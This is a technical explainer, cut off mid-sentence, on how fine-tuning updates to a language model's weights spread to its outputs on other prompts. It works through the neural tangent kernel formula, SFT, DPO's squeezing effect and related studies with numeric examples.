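# How gradient updates to a language model's weights change what it says

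## Weights, outputs and the map between them

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers used to multiply and combine the signals passing through the network. Training changes an answer only by changing weights, and many of the weights that affect one answer also affect others. This matters most in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, because developers usually want to change some answers and keep the rest.

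Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and added one odd text, which ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The text was one of the eight examples in each of 20 consecutive minibatches (the small groups that training processes together). As intended, "vermilion" became much more likely at the end of that text. But the model also began to give "vermilion" as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water ("often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion"), none of which appeared in the inserted text.

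The same researchers repeated the procedure with 1,320 texts, one at a time. For each text, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, both at the end of the training text and averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. Keywords that the model had given less than about a one-in-a-thousand chance in the training text before training tended to spill over into the unrelated prompts, while likelier ones hardly did. This pattern appeared after three presentations of a text. In Google's PaLM 2, the two ratios rose together during the first five training steps, but in the Llama and Gemma models they did not. Success on the training text is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's other outputs have changed. Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism.

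We can describe a training run as a path of weights, which training changes directly, or as a path of output probabilities, which determine what users see. We write θ for the complete list of weights. Training produces θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, each a point in *parameter space*, the set of all possible settings of the weights. We write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. For a fixed θ, these probabilities, over every prompt and every answer, form a point in *function space*, the set of all possible input-output behaviours.

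Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and every update. They attribute the difficulty of understanding deep learning to complexity rather than opacity. The complexity is considerable, since the strongest networks have trillions of weights, according to the *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

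### A model with two weights

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token it could write next. The *softmax* function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

A toy model has two tokens, "grey" and "vermilion", and two weights, *a* and *b*. The logit of "grey" is always 0. The logit of "vermilion" is *a* + *b* if the prompt is about joy and *a* if it is about sand. With *a* = −2 and *b* = 0, both prompts give "vermilion" a logit of −2, which softmax converts to a probability of e⁻²/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.12.

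Now train the toy to write "vermilion" after the joy prompt. The *loss* measures how badly the output misses the target; for language models it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to the target token, here −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13. The *gradient* ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Here it is about −0.88 for both a and b, so raising either weight lowers the loss. The *learning rate* η sets the size of the step, and gradient descent replaces the old weights with

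θ' = θ − η∇L(θ).

With η = 1, a becomes −1.12 and b becomes 0.88. The probability of "vermilion" after the joy prompt rises from 0.12 to 0.44 and the loss falls to 0.82. After the sand prompt, on which nobody trained, it rises from 0.12 to 0.25, because both prompts use a. (Real learning rates are far smaller. Sun and colleagues used 0.00005, with an optimiser called Adam that rescales the gradient weight by weight.)

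The *Jacobian* is the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. In the toy example, the row for the joy logit is (1, 1) and the row for the sand logit is (1, 0). Multiplying these rows by the weight change gives the change in the logits, 1.76 for joy and 0.88 for sand. How much training on joy changes the sand logit depends on the dot product of the two rows, which for real networks is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. The multiplication is exact in the toy example because the Jacobian is constant. In a real network the Jacobian depends on the weights, so the multiplication is an approximation that holds for small steps.

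To say how far a whole distribution has moved, researchers often use the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler):

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose a model answers "vermilion" 1 percent of the time before training and 50 percent of the time after, and answers "grey" the rest of the time. Using natural logarithms, the divergence with the "before" distribution first is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64. With the "after" distribution first, it is about 1.61. The formula averages over the first distribution, so an answer that has gone from rare to common counts heavily only when the "after" distribution comes first.

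### What the common fine-tuning methods do

Developers usually apply several kinds of fine-tuning in sequence. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that the family's reasoning models improved at each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

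*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) shows the model a prompt with an example answer and raises the probability of that answer, token by token. The loss is the toy's loss summed over the answer: −Σ log π_θ(next token | prompt and answer so far). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 recipe and counts about 2.1 million such examples in it. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated these stages on the version of Olmo 3 with seven billion weights, making two SFT passes through the data at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵.

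*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Earlier preference training first fitted a separate reward model to the preferences, and a poor reward model, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, harms everything learned from it. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), removed that step and the reinforcement learning that followed it. For one pair the loss, in the form that Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use, is

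L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, typically the result of SFT. β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts from the reference model, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. It depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it does not determine either answer's final probability.

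The source of the pairs also matters. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected answer from a very small one. This kind of training is *off-policy* because the answers come from somewhere other than the model being trained, whereas *on-policy* training uses answers sampled from the current model.

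*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it writes itself. An automatic checker marks each answer, for example to a mathematics problem, as right or wrong, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely. In the *WildTrace* runs, the model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a method called GRPO scored each against the group's average. If all eight earn the same reward, each scores zero and the comparison doesn't change the weights. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, one-eightieth of the SFT rate, and the run lasted 450 steps.

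*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) limits which weight changes are possible rather than setting a target for the outputs, and developers can combine it with any of the methods above. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a correction, ΔW = BA up to a constant factor, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, training adjusts only 32,768 numbers, but the product BA can change every entry. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, used LoRA to fine-tune a model of 1.28 billion weights by training 2.1 million numbers, or 0.16 percent of the total.

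### Why the map is hard to use

Each setting of a model's weights, θ, determines one function from inputs to outputs. But different settings can give the same function, and nearby settings can behave differently, so comparing weights isn't enough to tell how the outputs differ.

Many settings of the weights give the same outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's parameters but not what it computes, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) illustrates. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) reports that the feedforward layers of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, also have this symmetry.

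Symmetries of this sort preserve the outputs for every possible input. Many more weight changes preserve them only for the inputs somebody has checked. In the toy model, a person who asks only about sand can change b to any value and see no difference. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) looked for such changes in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In the second and third layers of networks that had fitted their data well, between 16 and 64 percent of the independent directions for changing a single layer's weights left the outputs on a fixed set of 10,000 training images unchanged, provided each hidden unit stayed on or off for the same images. In one example, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along these directions as along a generic one before the outputs shifted noticeably. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for a large language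 model.

There is indirect evidence from language models, though. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) tracked both the weights and the outputs of the open Pythia models over their original training. Late in training, the squared distance of the weights from their position at a given step grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps since then, as in a random walk. The KL divergence of the outputs grew only as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps gave roughly 1.6 times the divergence. Kishino and colleagues suggest that the outputs changed more slowly because the map from weights to outputs is many-to-one, but they call their analysis preliminary. Swapped units alone seem unlikely to explain the difference, since a slowly drifting network does not jump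 between reordered copies of itself. Continuous flat regions, where the weights can move with little effect on the outputs, fit better.

The other difficulty is that one weight affects outputs on many prompts. Subramanian and colleagues set a single weight to zero in Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. Its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 80.3 to 25.6 percent, about the level of guessing, and its loss on ordinary encyclopedia text became too large to compute. In a smaller model, OLMo-1B, they found nine weight positions that produced the largest internal spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried. Most weights are not this influential. Zeroing the two largest weights in the relevant layers of five other models had no measurable effect, though the researchers chose those weights by size alone and may have missed the critical ones. Mistral's weight is an extreme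 case, but a weight that affected only one prompt would be unusual, because the network uses the same matrices for all text.

Both facts are harder to handle because nobody can look up a model's output for every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, so every claim about the function from prompts to outputs rests on a sample of inputs that somebody chose. Ren and Sutherland tracked several kinds of answer to 500 prompts. Kishino and colleagues used 10,000 passages from one large text collection. They got nearly the same divergences with other random draws from that collection, but did not test other kinds of text. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, scored models on 24 traits, with at least 100 test questions each. They found that fine-tuning for cooperation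 also raised compliance with harmful requests, which they could detect only because they had written questions about such requests.

Two settings of the weights can produce the same outputs but respond differently to further training, so even a complete record of the outputs is not enough to predict how the model will respond. This is part of what Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the closure problem in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*. There are therefore two practical questions. The first is what we can infer from an update to the weights about the change in outputs, including outputs nobody tested. The second is what we can infer from a change in the outputs about the update that produced it.

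## How one gradient step changes other answers

A short formula gives the change in a model's outputs after one small step of plain gradient descent, including its outputs on prompts outside the training data. Ren and Sutherland worked it out for language-model fine-tuning, and several later papers build on their version. It involves one training example, with prompt x_u and target y_u, and one other prompt, x_o, whose answers we want to watch. (The letters stand for "updating" and "observing".) To begin with, every answer is a single token from a vocabulary of V tokens. Then

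Δ log π(· | x_o) = −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u) + a remainder of order η².

The left side is a column of V numbers, each the change in one token's log-probability. Logarithms are convenient because equal changes in log-probability multiply probabilities by equal factors. A rise of 0.1 multiplies a probability by about 1.105, whether the token started out common or rare.

### Deriving the formula

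Gradient descent moves the weights by Δθ = −η∇L. When the step is small, each log-probability on x_o changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient and Δθ (a first-order Taylor approximation). The error shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving η cuts it to about a quarter.

The weights influence a log-probability only by way of the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-probabilities on x_o is therefore A times J_o. The V × V matrix A gives the response of each log-probability to each logit, and J_o is the Jacobian on x_o, with one row per logit and one column per weight. The same rule applies to the loss on the training example. Its gradient is J_uᵀG, where G lists how fast the loss rises with each logit. Substituting both gives

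Δ log π ≈ A J_o (−η J_uᵀ G) = −η A (J_o J_uᵀ) G.

The product J_o J_uᵀ is K, the empirical neural tangent kernel.

G measures the error on the training example. For the usual loss, −log π(y_u | x_u), it is the model's vector of token probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for y_u. That entry is negative and all the others are positive, so gradient descent raises the logit of y_u and lowers the rest. Once the model gives y_u nearly all the probability, G is close to zero and further training on the example has almost no effect on the model's answer to any prompt.

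K carries the change from one prompt to the other. As in the two-weight toy model, each entry is the dot product of two Jacobian rows, one from J_o and one from J_u, so a weight contributes only if it affects both logits. If the last layer multiplies a vector of internal features by a matrix, that layer's share of K is the identity matrix times the dot product of the two prompts' feature vectors. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026), which derives a reinforcement-learning version of the formula, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between feature vectors from different samples in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) So almost any training example slightly changes the outputs on almost any prompt through the last layer alone.

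The matrix A turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Since log π_i is z_i minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, A = I − 1πᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and π holds the current probabilities on x_o. (An appendix to the paper prints this matrix with its rows and columns swapped.) Multiplying by A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by π, from every entry, so the probabilities still sum to one, to first order, and raising every logit equally has no effect.

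Ren, Guo and Sutherland derived an earlier version of the formula for image classifiers in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022). That version tracks probabilities instead of their logarithms. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), names the formula the AKG decomposition and calls G the prediction gap, K similarity and A normalization. "Similarity" here means how alike the current weights' responses to prompts are, which need not match a person's sense of which prompts are alike.

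*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that, to first order, a step that trains answer u changes the log-probability of answer v by the same amount as a step that trains v changes that of u. Both changes equal η times the dot product of the two log-probability gradients.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we train on the second with η = 0.1. Let K be the identity matrix, so the error on each token changes only that token's logit. We first look at the step's effect on the training prompt itself.

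| | Token 1 | Token 2 (target) | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| G | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Change in logit | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Change in log-probability, by the formula | −0.042 | 0.078 | −0.012 |
| Change in log-probability, exact | −0.043 | 0.077 | −0.013 |
| Probability after | 0.479 | 0.324 | 0.197 |

The logit changes are −0.1 times G. Their average, weighted by the probabilities, is −0.008, and subtracting that average from each change gives the fourth row. The formula's error is about 0.0014 here and would be about 0.0003 with η = 0.05. Larger steps give larger errors. In the toy model of joy and sand, where η was 1, the formula predicts that the log-probability of "vermilion" after the sand prompt rises by 0.78, but the actual rise is 0.72.

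The model gives the same three probabilities on a second, similar prompt, but K between the two prompts is half the identity matrix. The log-probabilities therefore change half as much as on the first prompt, by −0.021, 0.039 and −0.006.

The effect also depends on the model's current probabilities on the second prompt. Suppose it gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The logits still move by −0.025, 0.035 and −0.01, but the log-probabilities move by about −0.004, 0.056 and 0.011. The third token becomes more likely even though its logit fell, because the dominant first token's logit fell further. The target's relative gain is larger than in the earlier case, but its probability only rises from 0.05 to about 0.053, which a person reading the model's answers wouldn't notice.

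In the vermilion experiments, Sun and colleagues found that training on a text about a colour made its keyword much more likely after other prompts about colours. The increase was far smaller after prompts about countries or jobs, as we would expect if K is smaller between less related prompts. When they trained on two texts with different themes at once, each raised the probability of its keyword after other prompts about as much as it did alone. This also fits the formula, because the first-order effects of different examples add up.

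The formula explains the paper's main result less well: the spillover came mostly from keywords the model had found very unlikely. The target's entry in G is −0.999 for a keyword with probability 0.001 and −0.9 for one with probability 0.1, so the first push is almost equally strong in both cases and can't account for the difference. A less likely keyword takes longer to learn, so its error stays large over more steps, and K may also differ between surprising and unsurprising texts. Nobody has separated these two possibilities.

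### From digits to whole answers

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with LeNet, a small image classifier, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. A step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other pictures of 4s, and also for pictures of 9s, which look somewhat like 4s. It changes little for pictures that look quite different. These effects accumulate over many steps, and the trained network gives noticeably more probability to "9" on pictures of 4s than to most other wrong digits. The pairs 5 and 3, and 8 and 5, show the same pattern.

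Each token in a language model's answer depends on the ones before it, but two standard features of training still make the formula usable. With *teacher forcing*, the model computes the probability of each token in a given answer from the prompt and the true earlier tokens, rather than from tokens it has sampled. A *causal mask* prevents each position from using later tokens. The model can therefore process the prompt and the whole answer in one pass and output a separate set of logits at every position, much like a classifier that labels several things at once.

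Each position in the training answer then has its own error G_l, and each position in the watched answer has its own matrix A_m. The change at position m is

−η A_m (K_{m,1} G_1 + K_{m,2} G_2 + … + K_{m,L} G_L),

plus a remainder, where L is the length of the training answer. To get the change in the log-probability of a whole watched answer, we take the entry for the actual token at each position and add these up. The kernel now depends on the answers as well as the prompts, so we can ask how learning one answer to a question affects a different answer to the same question.

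This version covers fixed answers that somebody supplies. It does not directly describe what the model will write when it samples freely, because a small change in an early token can alter the rest of the answer.

### What supervised fine-tuning did to answers outside the training set

To test the account, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each training set was 5,000 examples from one of two public collections, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, in which every prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. SFT used only the preferred answers. They picked 500 of the training prompts as probes and prepared several other answers to each, including ChatGPT rephrasings, answers to different questions, shuffled words, and irrelevant sentences such as "The purple cat danced under the starry night sky with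 joyful abandon." Every 25 updates, or 100 training examples, they measured the average log-probability of each kind of answer.

| Answer to the probe prompt | Its log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer used in training | Rose throughout |
| The preferred answer to a different training question | Rose throughout, more slowly |
| The rejected answer, ChatGPT's rephrasings, an answer from the test set, a random English sentence | Rose slightly, then fell |
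| Shuffled words | Fell throughout |

Ren and Sutherland explain the curves by two opposing effects. Training on an answer pushes up the probability of other answers in proportion to the kernel between them and the trained answer. It also pushes down the probability of every other answer, because probabilities must sum to one. Early in training the errors, G, are large, so the upward push is stronger for most ordinary English text. As the model learns the training answers, G shrinks, the upward push on similar answers fades, and the downward push becomes the stronger of the two. On this account, shuffled words get almost no upward push, so their probability falls from the start. The probability of an answer to another training question keeps rising because the model also trains on that answer directly, after its own question.

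Ren, Guo and Sutherland had seen similar competition between training examples in image classifiers. When a training picture had the wrong label, the network's prediction for it often moved towards the right class first, because training on similar, correctly labelled pictures moved it in that direction. Once the network had learned those pictures, its errors on them shrank, and its prediction for the mislabelled picture moved towards the wrong label.

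During ordinary SFT, rephrasings of the preferred answer lost probability more slowly than the language model's own original answer, but rephrasings of the rejected answer did not. Training a Pythia model on the rejected answers instead reversed the pattern. Because only the choice of training answer changed, this comparison is better evidence than the shape of any single curve that training on one answer affects related ones.

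The push-down on other answers has to come from competition at individual tokens. In one comparison, the average log-probability of the trained answers rose from about −130 to about −90. A log-probability of −90 is a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so a whole answer that reaches it takes practically nothing away from the probability available to other answers. But if the trained answer begins with "I" and a rephrasing begins with "You", a step that makes "I" more likely as the first word makes "You" less likely. The positive entries of G in the formula already include this effect.

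The paper's appendix also complicates the explanation for shuffled words. According to the main text, the kernel between normal answers and shuffled ones should be very small. But the appendix estimates a lower bound on the kernel's size and finds that training on natural language has a strong negative influence on shuffled text, especially late in training. A high lower bound means the kernel is large. The probability of shuffled text therefore seems to fall because training pushes it down at each token, rather than because the text is too different for training to affect.

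The kernel also doesn't follow meaning closely. Good rephrasings of a trained answer became less likely in the later stages of training, while off-topic answers from the training set kept becoming more likely. Answers written by ChatGPT were all strongly linked to one another, whatever their topic, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the model may pick up on something distinctive in ChatGPT's phrasing.

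"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" uses the steady rise in the probability of answers to other questions to propose an explanation for one kind of hallucination. After SFT, a model asked one question may use phrases or facts from the answer to another question in the training set. The paper calls this explanation hypothetical, and it should still be treated that way, because the experiments measured the probability of borrowed answers that the researchers supplied. An answer can become far more likely and still almost never appear. The vermilion study comes closer to measuring actual behaviour. Sun and colleagues found that when the keyword's probability rose more, the model also used the word more often in sampled text. But they tested only single words, and the inserted text was deliberately strange.

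DPO adds a second term with the opposite sign, for the rejected answer, and its curves look very different from those of SFT.

### From one step to many

The formula describes one of the thousands of steps that the curves cover. We can add up the steps, but each one has its own A, K and G. We can calculate A and G from the current probabilities and the targets. K depends on the weights and can change as they change.

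Ren and Sutherland therefore assume that a training example's relative influence on other examples stays fairly stable. If learning one answer affects a second answer more than a third at one point in training, it should do so later as well. This is weaker than assuming that the kernel K stays constant, which they think may be too strong for fine-tuning a language model. For example, their assumption would still hold if every entry of K doubled.

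The researchers could check it directly for the digit classifier. They took 20 pictures of each digit and calculated the kernel for every pair of the 200 pictures throughout 1,000 passes over the training data. They summarised each 10 × 10 kernel by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first 30 or so passes were messy. After that, the norms still changed considerably, but their ranking across digits was generally stable. The kernel changed much less late in training, the phase the researchers consider most like fine-tuning.

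For language models the full kernel was too expensive, so they used a lower bound. The size of a product of matrices is at most the product of their sizes. Rearranging the formula, and ignoring the remainder, gives

‖Δ log π‖² / (‖A‖² ‖G‖²) ≤ η² ‖K‖².

Everything on the left comes from the model's outputs. This quantity and the average sign of the changes were relatively stable for the various kinds of answer during both SFT and DPO.

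A steady bound is weaker evidence that the kernel's pattern is steady than the test on digits is. In the three-token example, the left side is about 0.0048 and the right side is 0.03, so the bound captures only about a sixth of the kernel's squared size. That fraction depends on the direction of G and on the current probabilities, both of which change during training. We would expect a steady bound if the kernel's pattern were steady, but the pattern could also change without moving the bound much.

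Zhang and colleagues applied the same bound to larger models, with three and seven billion weights. They trained vision-language models from the Qwen2.5-VL family to solve jigsaw puzzles cut from photographs, and tracked the bound between the puzzle data and the models' earlier answers on a task of locating objects in pictures. The bound settled within a few dozen steps. It was much larger for training answers that gave only the solution than for answers that included reasoning, and the solution-only answers damaged old skills more. On one test of locating objects, the three-billion-weight model's score fell from 88.8 to 6.1 after training on solution-only answers, and to 74.2 after training on reasoning written by GPT-4o. They found the same ordering in Qwen2.5 text models trained on mathematics.

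But the size of the kernel did not explain all of the forgetting. Reasoning written by a version of the model itself did even less damage than GPT-4o's, leaving the score at 84.6, although GPT-4o's reasoning generally had the smaller bound on this model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra forgetting from GPT-4o's text to the lower probability the model assigned it before training. A norm measures the strength of a connection but not its direction, and a large influence can help an old answer as easily as harm it.

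Evidence is mixed on whether one example's influence on another stays stable during training. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check on LLaMA-3-8B that supports a nearly constant kernel, in a setting that concerns the model's output layer. But *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) shows, first in a small model and then in language models, that this influence can rise, fall and even change sign as a network passes through stages of learning. A nearly constant kernel is most plausible for a short fine-tuning run that teaches the model nothing structurally new. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies often assumed that fine-tuning stays close to a first-order approximation around the starting weights, without measuring how close.

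### From single answers to a kind of behaviour

Developers usually care about a whole class of answers, such as safe ones, rather than a particular text. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, extend the formula to the total probability S that a model's answer falls in a chosen class. With single-token answers, and training on the same prompt that we watch, a step changes S by

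ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) (q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀ K (p − π).

Here q⁺ is the model's distribution over answers within the class, q⁻ is its distribution over answers outside it, and p is the training target. In the three-token example, if the class contains tokens 2 and 3, then S is 0.5, q⁺ is (0, 0.6, 0.4), q⁻ is (1, 0, 0), and the formula gives a rise of 0.021. Adding up the changes in the two tokens' probabilities gives the same number.

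The factor S(1 − S) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always or nearly never gives an answer in the class. Huang and colleagues split the rest into two parts. The part containing p is the pull of the new data, which they call the driving force. The part containing −π comes from the model's existing distribution, and they call it the rebound force. If K is the identity, the rebound force is

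−S Σ(q⁺)² + (1 − S) Σ(q⁻)².

A sum of squared probabilities is large when the distribution is concentrated on a few answers. So a model whose safe answers are all similar should lose them faster under later training than a model whose safe answers are varied.

They tested this prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a deliberately varied set. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. In both cases, when compared at the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost it faster.

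The ordering agrees with the theory, but an explanation that doesn't involve a kernel might predict the same ordering. Huang and colleagues could not measure K or the conditional distributions at this scale, and they present the results as consistent with the theory rather than as a measurement of the two forces. They also adopt Ren and Sutherland's assumption that the kernel is relatively stable, and say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

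### What the kernel costs to compute

For a model with 2.8 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the Jacobian at a single position has 1.4 × 10¹⁴ entries, or about 560 terabytes at four bytes each. Multiplying two such matrices gives one V × V block of the kernel. A training answer of 100 tokens and a watched answer of 50 tokens need 5,000 of these blocks. Even much smaller problems can require impractical amounts of storage. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) calculates that storing the Jacobian for 1,000 inputs, 100 million weights and 100 possible outputs would take 40,000 gigabytes.

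We can find the effect of one particular step without building the kernel K. The formula contains K multiplied by G, which is J_o(J_uᵀG), and J_uᵀG is the ordinary gradient of the loss that training computes anyway. We can multiply J_o by that vector without storing J_o or K. For one particular answer, we only need the dot product of two gradients, each with one entry per weight. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* uses products of this kind to find the kernel's dominant directions in a language model without building the kernel. A researcher with access to the model can also take the step and measure the outputs again. We need the kernel itself to know how strongly two prompts are connected regardless of the current error, or to compare many possible training examples before using any of them.

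Several methods reduce this computation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token of each answer and adds an approximation so that the calculation fits in GPU memory. The first token helps predict whether a model will refuse, but is much less useful for predicting whether a long answer is correct. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) combines random projection, which replaces each long gradient with a much shorter vector that roughly preserves dot products, with a reduced set of data and gradients. On image-classification benchmarks, this cut the computation needed to build the kernel by four to six orders of magnitude. The reduction may be smaller for language models, which have far more possible outputs at each position.

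### What changes with Adam

The derivation used plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. On the first step, the size of the gradient cancels out, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η in the direction opposite its gradient.

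For this early phase, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) replaces the kernel with a dot product between one gradient and the signs of the other. This is reasonable because, in the paper's experiments, fine-tuning using only the signs of the gradient performs about as well as using Adam.

Replacing a plain gradient step with a sign-based one can reverse the predicted effect on another answer. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of the log-probability is (3, −1) for the watched answer and (1, 4) for the training answer. The dot product of these gradients is −1, so a plain gradient step that makes the training answer more likely makes the watched answer less likely. A sign-based step uses only the signs of the training gradient, (1, 1), whose dot product with (3, −1) is 2, so it makes the watched answer more likely. If the two answers swap roles, the dot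 product is −3 instead of 2, so the symmetry of influence that Zhang and colleagues prove for plain gradient descent does not hold for sign-based steps.

Later in training, Adam's running averages mix in gradients from many earlier examples, so each update depends on the whole history of the run. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* cites concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, which found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large, for instance late in training. The first half of the derivation still works, because it doesn't depend on how the weight change was produced. For any sufficiently small Δθ, the log-probabilities on x_o change by about A J_o Δθ. Anyone with the weights from before and after an Adam step can use this to estimate the step's effect on other prompts, but can't attribute that effect to the latest batch alone.

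## How training against an answer can make good answers less likely

DPO often makes both the preferred and rejected answers less likely when they come from somewhere other than the model itself. Ren and Sutherland saw this in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, as several other groups had earlier. The rephrasings and other related answers they tracked also became less likely.

DPO's loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose training divides the preferred answer's probability by 10 and the rejected answer's by 1,000. This makes the ratio of the first to the second 100 times larger, and the loss depends only on how that ratio changes. But probabilities sum to one, so other answers must have gained the probability these two lost, and they may be worse than either.

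### The two terms of the DPO gradient

The DPO loss for one pair of answers is −log σ(m). The margin m, the difference inside σ in the loss given earlier, measures how much better the model separates the two answers than the frozen reference model does. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δθ = ηβ(1 − σ(m)) [∇ log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻|x)].

The first gradient in the brackets pushes the preferred answer's probability up, as SFT would. The second, which is subtracted, pushes the rejected answer's probability down. Both are multiplied by β(1 − σ(m)), which is β/2 at the start and shrinks as the margin grows. In the notation of the previous section, each term has its own kernel and its own error.

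As training succeeds, the error on a preferred token shrinks, as in SFT, because the token becomes more likely, but the error on a rejected token grows because the token becomes less likely. That error is −0.3 at a probability of 0.7 and −0.99 at 0.01. Only the shared factor can offset this growth. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes the instability to the error on rejected tokens. When the rejected answer is already easy to tell apart from the preferred one, the shared factor often shrinks too little to make up for the large error.

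In the doctoral thesis, Ren warns more generally that many methods of training against an answer simply reverse the sign of the learning rate, while the established convergence guarantees are for gradient descent on an ordinary loss.

### Where the probability goes

A simple example shows what the negative push does alone. A model has four possible one-token answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. We update the logits directly, so the kernel is the identity matrix. A step of size 1 against one answer adds each answer's probability to its logit, and also subtracts 1 from the logit of the answer we are training against.

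| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Logit change, step against answer 4 | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability after that step | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Logit change, step against answer 1 | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Probability after that step | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

The step against answer 4 lowers its probability by only 0.008, because that probability was already close to zero. Yet answer 1 gains 0.103, nearly all of it from answers 2 and 3. Answer 2 loses almost a third of its probability although nobody trained against it, and it could be the answer a developer prefers. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. The same step against answer 1 raises the probability of all three other answers.

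A simple rule for small steps explains the difference. An answer becomes more likely if its logit rises by more than the average rise, weighted by the probabilities. When we train against answer j, another answer i therefore gains only if

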